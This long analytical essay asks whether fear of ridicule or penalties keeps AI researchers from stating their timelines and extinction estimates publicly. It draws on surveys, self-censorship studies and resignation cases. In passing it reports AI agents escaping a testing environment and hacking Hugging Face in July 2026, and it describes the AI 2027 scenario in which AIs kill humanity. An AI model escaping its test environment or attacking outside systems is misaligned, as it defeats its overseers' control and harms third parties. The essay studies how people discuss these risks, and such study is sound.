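Of these experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term means that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. For "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, the figure was 58%. Even "the AI alignment problem", the challenge of getting AI to pursue human values reliably, was unfamiliar to 33%. Field concluded that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

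If he is right, many experts who make no public claims about AI risk have no forecast to withhold, so removing every social penalty would not lead them to make such claims.

The survey only partly supports this explanation. People can know an idea without knowing its name, and 51% of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Respondents were also unfamiliar with some technical terms from their own field. For example, 41% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

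People who knew the safety terms were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the link was weak. For instrumental convergence, the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The worry could also have come first, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers, who know these terms from their work, may account for part of the correlation.

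Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* news article about preventing misuse of AI. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, and their views hardly changed whichever text they got.

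The warnings had less effect than they should have if experts were unconcerned only because they hadn't heard the arguments. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the final part of the survey. With groups that small, the experiment could have detected only a large change.

The respondents' comments are more revealing about ridicule. When asked what was wrong with the text they had read, one complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph and added that "anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that". Another compared a similar argument to the "bullshit thinking" of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Field published only a selection of comments, so they can't show how common such contempt is, but they do show what a researcher who uses a trend line to predict when AGI will arrive might hear from some colleagues.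 Part of this is ordinary scientific criticism, which a forecaster who makes a poor argument should expect. But the difference between criticism and ridicule may not matter much to a nervous PhD student.

Ignorance and fear can also reinforce each other. If a subject has a reputation for attracting cranks, supervisors won't assign papers about it, and students will learn little about it. A survey ten years later would find researchers who sincerely have no opinion, even though a social penalty is part of the reason they lack interest. Field's data can't rule out that this has happened with AI risk.

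Most of his respondents treated catastrophic risk as a legitimate subject. Answering anonymously, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about it. Yet 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A researcher who holds both views could sign a public call to take AI risk seriously without expecting a catastrophe.

The University of Manchester press release *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports that engineers understand the ethical risks but that workplace culture prevents them from acting. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study behind it, said that more intensive training for individual engineers would not make the difference. The study was about building AI products ethically, and engineers who know a product's risks may still have given little thought to when AGI will arrive.

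### Self-censorship and harassment in other sciences

Psychologists have questioned their own colleagues more directly. In 2021 Cory Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 US psychology professors for *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, published in 2024. They asked the professors how confident they were in ten controversial conclusions, several about differences between the sexes or between racial groups, and how free they felt to express their views.

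Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported more self-censorship, which can distort a field's apparent consensus. Clark and colleagues could detect this pattern only because they asked each professor both what they believed and how much they self-censored.

Almost all the professors worried that they would face social sanctions if they stated their beliefs. Tenured professors, who are very hard to dismiss, reported as much fear and self-censorship as untenured ones. This is some evidence against the theory that an established reputation makes people bolder, and it suggests that senior AI researchers may not be much freer to speak than their students. Most of the professors opposed punishing colleagues for controversial conclusions. They may therefore have overestimated how hostile a typical colleague would be, although a few hostile colleagues are enough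 to organize a campaign against someone.

The psychologists mainly feared moral condemnation, while the PhD student in the AI interviews feared looking like a crank. A reputation for eccentricity may be easier to live down than one for bigotry, so the amount of self-censorship in psychology is a poor guide to the amount in AI.

In 2021, the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19 and asked about harassment. Of the 321 who responded, more than two-thirds reported negative experiences after media appearances or social media posts. About 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15% had received death threats. Scientists who had suffered abuse had more reason to respond, so these shares are probably higher than the rates among all scientists who spoke publicly. The survey also left out scientists who had never spoken publicly, including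 any who kept quiet because they saw what happened to others.

The finding that 15% of COVID-19 scientists received death threats may not apply to AI researchers who speak publicly. The COVID-19 scientists were commenting on vaccines and lockdowns that affected almost everyone's daily life, and claims about when AGI will arrive have rarely aroused such anger. That could change as AI takes over more work and becomes a bigger issue in elections.

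A survey of AI researchers could copy Clark and colleagues' design. It would ask each person for a timeline and a P(doom), and ask how freely she would state both under her own name. Comparing the answers of people with short and long timelines would show which group holds back more.

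## What happened to people who spoke, from 2023 to 2026

Until somebody runs that survey, the most detailed evidence about penalties comes from people who spoke publicly about AI and can describe what followed. Their cases show what a penalty looks like and how severe it can be, but not how many others it silenced, because researchers who decided against speaking leave no letters or interviews to study.

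### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI risk, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. On Twitter he said he wanted to discuss the dangers without having to consider how this affected Google. He added that he thought Google had acted very responsibly.

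Hinton did not accuse Google of threatening him. Employees can hold back out of loyalty as well as fear, and his explanation sounds more like loyalty. He was also 75 and famous, so he had less to lose by leaving than a 30-year-old researcher with a mortgage would.

Later that month, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction. In a short preamble, the organizers wrote that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement was meant to overcome this obstacle. They gave no data on how many people found it difficult, but a public list of signatures is the kind of remedy that would follow from Kuran's model.

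The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Signing did the three men no visible harm. After they signed, an engineer at one of their companies could call extinction a serious risk and point out that her chief executive had signed a statement saying so.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

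Contractual penalties are easier to document than ridicule. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused. AIWI estimates that he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. When the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

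AIWI also cites a claim in an online post that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life and that only five had been publicly confirmed as released. If that is right, it is the closest thing in any of these cases to a count of people with a reason to keep quiet. It is a poor measure of how many had something to say, because many may have had no complaint about OpenAI, and the agreements covered criticism of the company, not forecasts. A former employee could have published a date for AGI, but she would have found it harder to explain that her estimate of the danger was high because of how OpenAI had behaved.

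In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements to suppress concerns about risk, and to let staff raise these concerns anonymously. Seven of the 13 gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at either company.

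The letter said that some signatories feared retaliation. The six unnamed signatories were willing to make the claim publicly, so they can't have been indifferent or undecided, and fear is the natural explanation for their anonymity. The two who had already left OpenAI couldn't be fired, but they may still have had equity or future jobs to protect. The letter warned of dangers up to human extinction but gave no dates or probabilities, so the anonymous signatures showed the public that six more insiders were worried but added no forecasts.

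AIWI followed six named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies, including Kokotajlo. Three founded organizations. One still works for the company where they raised concerns. Another, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety problems at Tesla, won both of his legal cases and remains unemployed. AIWI chose its examples from more than 70 cases, and most of them concern a company's products or conduct. They are better evidence about the penalties for accusing an employer than about the penalties for predicting AGI.

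In February 2026, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and had used it to identify employees who could have leaked information to the press. Since then, staff who talk to reporters anonymously have had less reason to feel safe.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that more than 1,300 current employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Far fewer people had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, and none of its named signatories was a current OpenAI employee.

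On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned in seven posts on X. He had worked on the initial training of AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

The word "could" in that sentence removes its apparent deadline, so Coxon will not have been wrong if everybody is alive in 2031. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes another of his posts, in which he predicted that "superhuman systems that can hack anything" would come "soon". The checkable part of his claim was about his colleagues' beliefs, and some of them confirmed it almost immediately.

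Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Joe Benton, also a researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". People who reply to a viral post are self-selected, so these replies show that some people at Anthropic hold this belief but not that it is typical. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that a substantial group of employees at leading companies hold views similar to Coxon's, though he wasn't sure they were a majority.

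Hubinger's estimate is much closer to a checkable claim than anything in Coxon's thread, because it gives an event, a deadline in September 2036 and a minimum probability. It also carries almost no risk of embarrassing him, since a forecast of 10% gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 if humanity survives, and no one will be left to score it otherwise. He did risk displeasing his employer, Anthropic, which was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public as early as the following month.

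Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made punishment look unlikely when he told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo (2026) quotes the remark in *I Agree With Jacob* and points out that the two men wanted different things. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to pace development without halting it. An Anthropic employee would therefore contradict Amodei by calling for a ban, but not by saying that AI might kill everyone.

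Coxon also alleged that AI executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". He didn't name any executives or describe any conversations. Some executives have expressed alarm in public. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "humanity needs to wake up". Coxon's posts don't show how much more frightened they are in private, if at all. An executive who softens her language before a share sale may also be doing so out of concern about investors rather than fear of ridicule.

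The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, a sudden shift of the kind Kuran modelled. Paddo agrees, and credits the thread's huge audience to colleagues who confirmed it. But little was hidden from anyone who followed the field. Amodei had signed the extinction statement three years before, and the July letter had over a thousand signatures. To show that Hubinger or Marks had hidden their opinions, we would need dated private messages that differ from what they said publicly before September.

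Lichtenberg prefers another idea, the availability cascade, which Kuran developed with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The public had also become more willing to listen. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and opposition to new data centres had risen sharply. Both could have happened even if no one at an AI company had been hiding anything.

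The resignation cost Coxon money. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI. Critics questioned how long he had worked at Anthropic and noted that *The Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post. Lambert, who disagreed with Coxon about extinction, thought he was sincere and objected that various factions had used details of his account and his personal life to scapegoat him.

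The journalist Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, said Coxon's post was vague and offered no proof, and quoted the technology writer Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini also saw an advantage in the vagueness, because other researchers might find it easier to speak if nobody expected them to provide documents.

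Despite this, Coxon kept speaking publicly. He gave interviews the day he resigned, and a month later he was due to testify before New York City Council, along with Kokotajlo and former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner. One of the bills under discussion would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

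### What speakers gained

Coxon's audience was enormous, even by comparison with people who had resigned from the same companies with similar warnings.

| Who resigned | What they warned of | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in two days |
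| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies were "gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days |

Leike and Sharma had both led safety work and Coxon had not, so seniority doesn't explain the difference. A researcher thinking of resigning can't count on an audience like Coxon's and might get one like Sharma's instead. *Gizmodo*'s *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* summed up Sharma's letter as "extreme vagueposting". Being vague didn't protect Sharma from ridicule or stop Coxon from becoming famous.

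People who warn about AI can also find work. Anthropic hired Leike the same month he left OpenAI. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts, and his appearance on Joe Rogan's popular podcast came out on the day of Coxon's thread. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the Future of Life Institute is the largest funder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Some of Coxon's critics suggested that grants from safety organizations were behind his resignation. Even paddo's sympathetic account does not answer this claim, though paddo considers it thin.

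Someone who already fears AI therefore has employers to turn to if she loses her job over saying so. That makes speaking less risky, at least for people with the right skills and contacts. Lambert thinks audiences reward warnings for a simpler reason, that "fear sells". If he is right, the public record could overstate the danger even while individual researchers are penalized for speaking, because one frightening thread can reach more people than all of that year's cautious papers. The rewards for Leike, Sharma and Coxon did not depend on accuracy, since none of their warnings gave a date by which they could be checked.

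### AI 2027 and its moving dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes, with dates, how AI agents might learn to write software without help and then build ever smarter versions of themselves. In one ending, the AIs kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the website, and the authors had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. One critic had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, so the critic examined the code behind the timelines. Few warnings about AI are specific enough to check this way. Being specific made the authors easy to criticize, and critics addressed their methods as well as their conclusions.

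Many readers took the year in the title as a prediction, though Kokotajlo has said that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. Around the end of 2025, the group released a new model with later dates. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in about 2034. The word "delays" in the headline makes a changed estimate sound like a missed deadline.

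AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that recent news stories, including one in *The Guardian* under almost the same headline, contained substantial errors. The project had announced the revision itself, and Kokotajlo had written on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. Critics could treat the change as a failed prophecy, and defenders could treat it as an honest response to new evidence. Both sides could argue from the same public dates, which would not have been possible with Sharma's letter.

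By mid-2026 the scenario looked better. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. At that pace, an event predicted for two years after publication would arrive roughly three to ten months late. The scenario's own authors made this estimate, and a steady pace so far doesn't guarantee the much stranger events in the later chapters. Still, a delay of a few months is very different from what the earlier headlines would have led readers to expect.

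Kokotajlo remained willing to admit mistakes. After the Hugging Face attack, he told reporters that he had expected AI agents to be more selfish and to inform on one another, which they hadn't done. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes him. But his group's forecasts changed in form. The late-2025 model contained no date for the destruction of humanity, and the mid-2026 forecasts apply only if development goes as fast as technically feasible. That condition is reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training, but it means a missed date may not count against the forecast, because the group can fairly reply that companies slowed down.

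A junior researcher watching this would have seen mocking headlines, a large audience and no lost jobs. But Kokotajlo runs his own organization, and a university department or an AI company might be less patient with an employee whose name appeared in a headline about a delayed forecast of humanity's destruction.

### Officials and subpoenas

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay complaining that many people were "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity". In October 2025, David Sacks of the White House answered on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening the government into writing rules that favoured the company. Clark found this perplexing, according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. Clark's essay contained no forecast for Sacks to dispute, and Sacks questioned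 Clark's motives instead, much as the legislator does in Morris's model.

Amodei then published a blog post about how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, including the company's federal contracts. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) noted that AI companies out of favour with the administration could lose such contracts and their influence over policy. Anthropic had clearly felt the pressure, but Amodei's "humanity needs to wake up" essay appeared only three months later, so Sacks seems to have changed the company's diplomacy more than its warnings. The episode may also have affected what staff below the chief executive chose to post.

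In 2025, OpenAI had a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, to the home of a non-profit advocate. He had campaigned for SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to be more open about safety. Platformer describes the subpoena as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was directing or influencing non-profits. AIWI counts OpenAI's subpoenas to its non-profit critics as an attempt to deter disclosures.

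OpenAI undisputedly sent the subpoenas, but its motive is disputed. A company that is being sued may legitimately ask who is paying its opponent's allies, but a small charity has to hire a lawyer to answer, whatever the company's motive. Josh Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, criticized the subpoenas on X and said he was possibly risking his whole career by doing so. He stayed at the company, so he either overestimated the risk or was lucky, but his remark still shows that a well-established insider thought criticizing his employer might end his career. The advocate spoke publicly about the subpoena, and SB 53 became law.

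### The firebombing and the argument over blame

On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, according to federal charges. The attack injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, who prosecutors say was carrying a document that described a plan to kill Altman, appeared to list other AI executives and referred to humanity's "impending extinction". Two days later, police arrested two people over gunfire near the house. News reports called this a second attack, but OpenAI said the gunfire had nothing to do with Altman.

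Sriram Krishnan, the White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. He singled out the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book. NonZero Newsletter reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said such ideas "do have consequences" when people make them public. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, argued that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young followers even when it contains no call for violence.

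Accuracy does not protect people from blame for a forecast that a disturbed reader might act on, and strong supporting evidence could make matters worse. Some people replied to Krishnan that AI executives had been issuing the same warnings for years. Platformer made the same point about Altman, who had responded to the attack by asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz accepted part of the criticism and rejected the rest. He thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, but he told people who share this fear to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, even if they believe it. He defended stating one's P(doom), or saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. By his standard, a checkable claim is among the safest things to say, because it predicts an outcome without calling anyone wicked. He also reported attacks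 on any attempt to put a probability on existential risk, including the complaint that this is "using probability as a weapon".

Others taunted people who condemned the violence, telling them they couldn't really believe in extinction if they weren't willing to fight. People who said they expected catastrophe could therefore be accused of inciting violence, and also of insincerity if they spoke peacefully.

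Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. The group said none contained an explicit call for violence and that he had never been a member. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organization, told Goldman she felt "really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, a leader of the smaller group Stop AI, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, although she thought peaceful organizing had become more important. Nothing else in these accounts comes as close to showing that Krishnan's side of the argument made people want to stay quiet. Any such reluctance didn't last everywhere, since Hubinger published his estimate five months later.

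Some people withhold their P(doom) for other reasons. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the different things people mean by "doom", explains that its author decided not to give his in public "on consequentialist grounds", at least until he could separate those meanings. He worries about how the number would affect other people's thinking.

People on the other side of the argument have faced threats and violence too. Moreno-Gama allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside OpenAI's offices. Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told staff there to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to its offices and murder people. Stop AI has since said it removed him that year. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of a city councillor who had backed a data centre. A Princeton research group counted at least six cases in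 a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policies or data centres.

These victims became targets because of what they were building or approving, not because of a forecast. Still, an engineer who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible now has a reason not to say so on a website that shows her photograph and employer. None of the reports describes an engineer who made that choice, but someone who did would be unlikely to tell a journalist.

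### Penalties for critics and ethics researchers

In the week of the firebombing, Gary Marcus reported on social media that an investor had called for violence against him and that another had lied about him. Marcus has argued for years that current AI systems are overrated, a view unwelcome to people who have invested in them. He continued his criticism afterward.

Moderates get abuse from people who fear AI. Mowshowitz asked his own side to stop "yelling venom" at people such as the policy writer Dean Ball, and to stop assuming that anyone who praises an AI company does so in bad faith to win its favour. He included himself among the targets. A researcher who expects serious accidents but not extinction could face such suspicion from one camp and be called a doomer by the other.

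Lambert holds roughly that position, and he thought Coxon's resignation had made it harder to defend. He described "a very narrow path" for people who believe in AI risks but don't worry about extinction. He also felt "particularly exposed" as a supporter of open models, which anyone can download and modify. He feared a change in policy, since one deliberate attack with an open model could lead to severe restrictions. In the same post, he wrote that people at the leading companies work with "a religious energy" and are often out of touch. Such a remark could make one of their employees hesitate to publish a short timeline. A reader who disagreed with him about nearly everything began by congratulating him and asked to be corrected.

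The clearest case of someone losing a job predates all of these. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models. According to AIWI, her manager had approved the work before executives blocked it, and Google pushed her out. Google said it had accepted her resignation. About 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her, members of Congress made inquiries, and Google reorganized its work on AI ethics. Gebru founded her own research institute and became a prominent critic of talk about extinction from AI, which she considers a distraction from existing harms.

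Her case is little evidence of what happens to people who publish dates or probabilities, because her paper was about existing technology and Google did not part with her for doubting that AI would cause extinction. No one described here, including her, is known to have lost a job over a forecast of high or low risk. Smaller penalties would be much harder to find, because a scientist who is denied a grant or dropped from a shortlist seldom learns whether a prediction contributed.

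## How the public record differs from anonymous surveys

Social penalties too small to trace in any one career could still change the public record as a whole. If researchers who expect advanced AI soon keep quiet for fear of ridicule, the dates people publish under their own names should be later, on average, than those in anonymous surveys. If doubters keep quiet instead, published dates should be earlier. AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace, compared the two a decade ago and found that published dates were earlier.

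### Why early dates get published

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015, revised 2017) gives five reasons why people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to appear in the public record, and none of them involves a penalty.

People mostly state opinions they think others don't share. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", but hit counts are a poor guide to how many people believe in it. This habit leads people to publish both very early and very late dates for human-level AI. Concern about AI adds only early dates, because someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print the book.

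People who collect predictions can also skew the record toward early dates. The MIRI dataset, an early collection, originally counted futurist Ray Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction, but had no entry for Mitchell Kapor, who bet against him. Careful collectors can run into the same problem. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five will have no reason to, so a reader of all ten books would find only dates before 2050.

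The fifth reason is that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers in the first place.

AI Impacts expected the first four biases to be much weaker in surveys. A survey asks everyone the same question, so nobody needs a striking opinion to justify answering. People usually decide whether to take part before they see most of the questions. Answering takes minutes rather than the years needed to write a book, and anonymous respondents get no credit for promoting a cause.

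Surveys gave later dates than public statements. AI Impacts put the difference between the medians at less than a decade, "at a very rough estimate". It knew of no other reason for the gap, so it took this as evidence that some of these biases were real.

The surplus of early dates in the public record counts against the simple view that ridicule keeps short timelines out of it. But fear of ridicule could still make public statements differ from surveys, a possibility AI Impacts did not consider. A penalty on short timelines could have reduced the surplus without eliminating it, as is possible in the earlier example of 100 researchers. A penalty on long timelines could also explain the gap, although the ordinary reasons explain it well enough without one.

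### Optimists who join the field

Anonymity does not reduce the fifth bias, so that bias needs separate treatment. Someone who joined the field because she expected fast progress will give an early date in an anonymous survey as well as in a book.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median of other AI researchers. AI researchers expected it sooner than people outside AI, perhaps by several decades, though that sample was small. AI Impacts treated these gaps as rough upper limits on selection bias. It couldn't rule out that AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner because they knew more about it.

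A small group of optimists can have a large effect on the record. Of the 41 statements made since 2000 in the MIRI dataset, 13 came from AGI researchers. If each of them gave a date 20 years earlier than an ordinary AI researcher would have, replacing them with ordinary researchers would move the average date about six years later, which is most of the gap AI Impacts found between statements and surveys. Surveys at the time often targeted AGI researchers too, so both the statements and the surveys probably included the same optimists. Comparing the statements with a survey of the whole field would show the optimists' effect.

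### What researchers answered in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the best-known survey of the field. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before answered it. The journal version came out in October 2025, when the answers were two years old.

Their combined answers put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the previous year's survey, the 50% date was 2060.

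These dates depend heavily on the wording. Respondents who were asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put that date 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2116. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), analysts also have to make several judgements when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. A gap of less than ten years between public statements and surveys is therefore smaller than the gap between answers to two versions of one survey question.

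Each respondent also answered a question about how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be, and one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the fourth. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Seniority had little effect on the probabilities people gave for extremely bad outcomes, so if junior researchers turn out to say less about extinction in public, the reason probably isn't a difference in belief.

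### Who took part, and who objected

Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. If researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up about 23% of the field, rather than the 38% found among respondents.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think the bias was smaller than that. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Among respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines no more than a few times, the median probability of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

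The last check is the most convincing, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote their view of it. This makes it hard to attribute the 5% median to large numbers of worried activists responding. But people who find the subject silly may still have deleted the invitation. When AI Impacts asked people who declined the following year's survey why they had done so, only 12 replied. Two of them said they feared consequences of such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down.

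Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because of its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. The question about long-run effects did require this, but the extinction questions did not, and they produced similar answers.

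Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she was busy. She suspected that the people who answer such e-mails are more junior or more eager to be heard, and she noted that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who worry about extinction. Grace replied that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction.

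Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. That matters less here than it would in a study of the risk itself, because people can hide careless beliefs as easily as careful ones. But only about 10% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs, and anyone who first estimated the chance of human extinction while answering the survey had not been hiding that estimate beforehand.

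AI Impacts has since published another survey, conducted in 2024, titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought"*. Opinions about what to do may have changed too. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

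### Named estimates beside the survey

Grace and colleagues list two estimates that well-known writers on AI risk had published under their own names. Holden Karnofsky's median date was 2060, the same as the 2022 survey's, and Ajeya Cotra's was 2040. Neither writer used the survey's definition, and two people are too few to show a pattern.

Publicly stated estimates of P(doom), such as Hinton's and Yampolskiy's, are much higher than the survey's median of 5%. If fear of ridicule were the main influence on public estimates, we would expect them to be lower than anonymous ones. But a researcher who puts the chance at 0.1% has little reason to announce it and is unlikely to appear on a list of estimates, for the reasons AI Impacts gave about dates.

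Who answers can affect the results more than whether they are named. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question about extinction and disempowerment to an audience at Harvard. Their median answer before the event began was in the 40–60% range. Neither people who attend an event on this subject nor people who publish a P(doom) are typical.

### Five per cent and three per cent

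A larger survey seems to contradict Grace and colleagues. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers an open question about their worries, and only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of survey | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 authors at six AI venues | 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online |
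| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median of 5% | 3.4% named existential risk |

Both results could be true of the same people, because Grace and colleagues asked how likely a disaster is, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name only one worry. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and was almost certain that AI would spread misinformation, the median answer to the first question would be 5%, and hardly anyone would name extinction in answer to the second.

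In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh of the 11 scenarios for concern, even though the typical respondent gave extinction or something like it at least a 5% chance.

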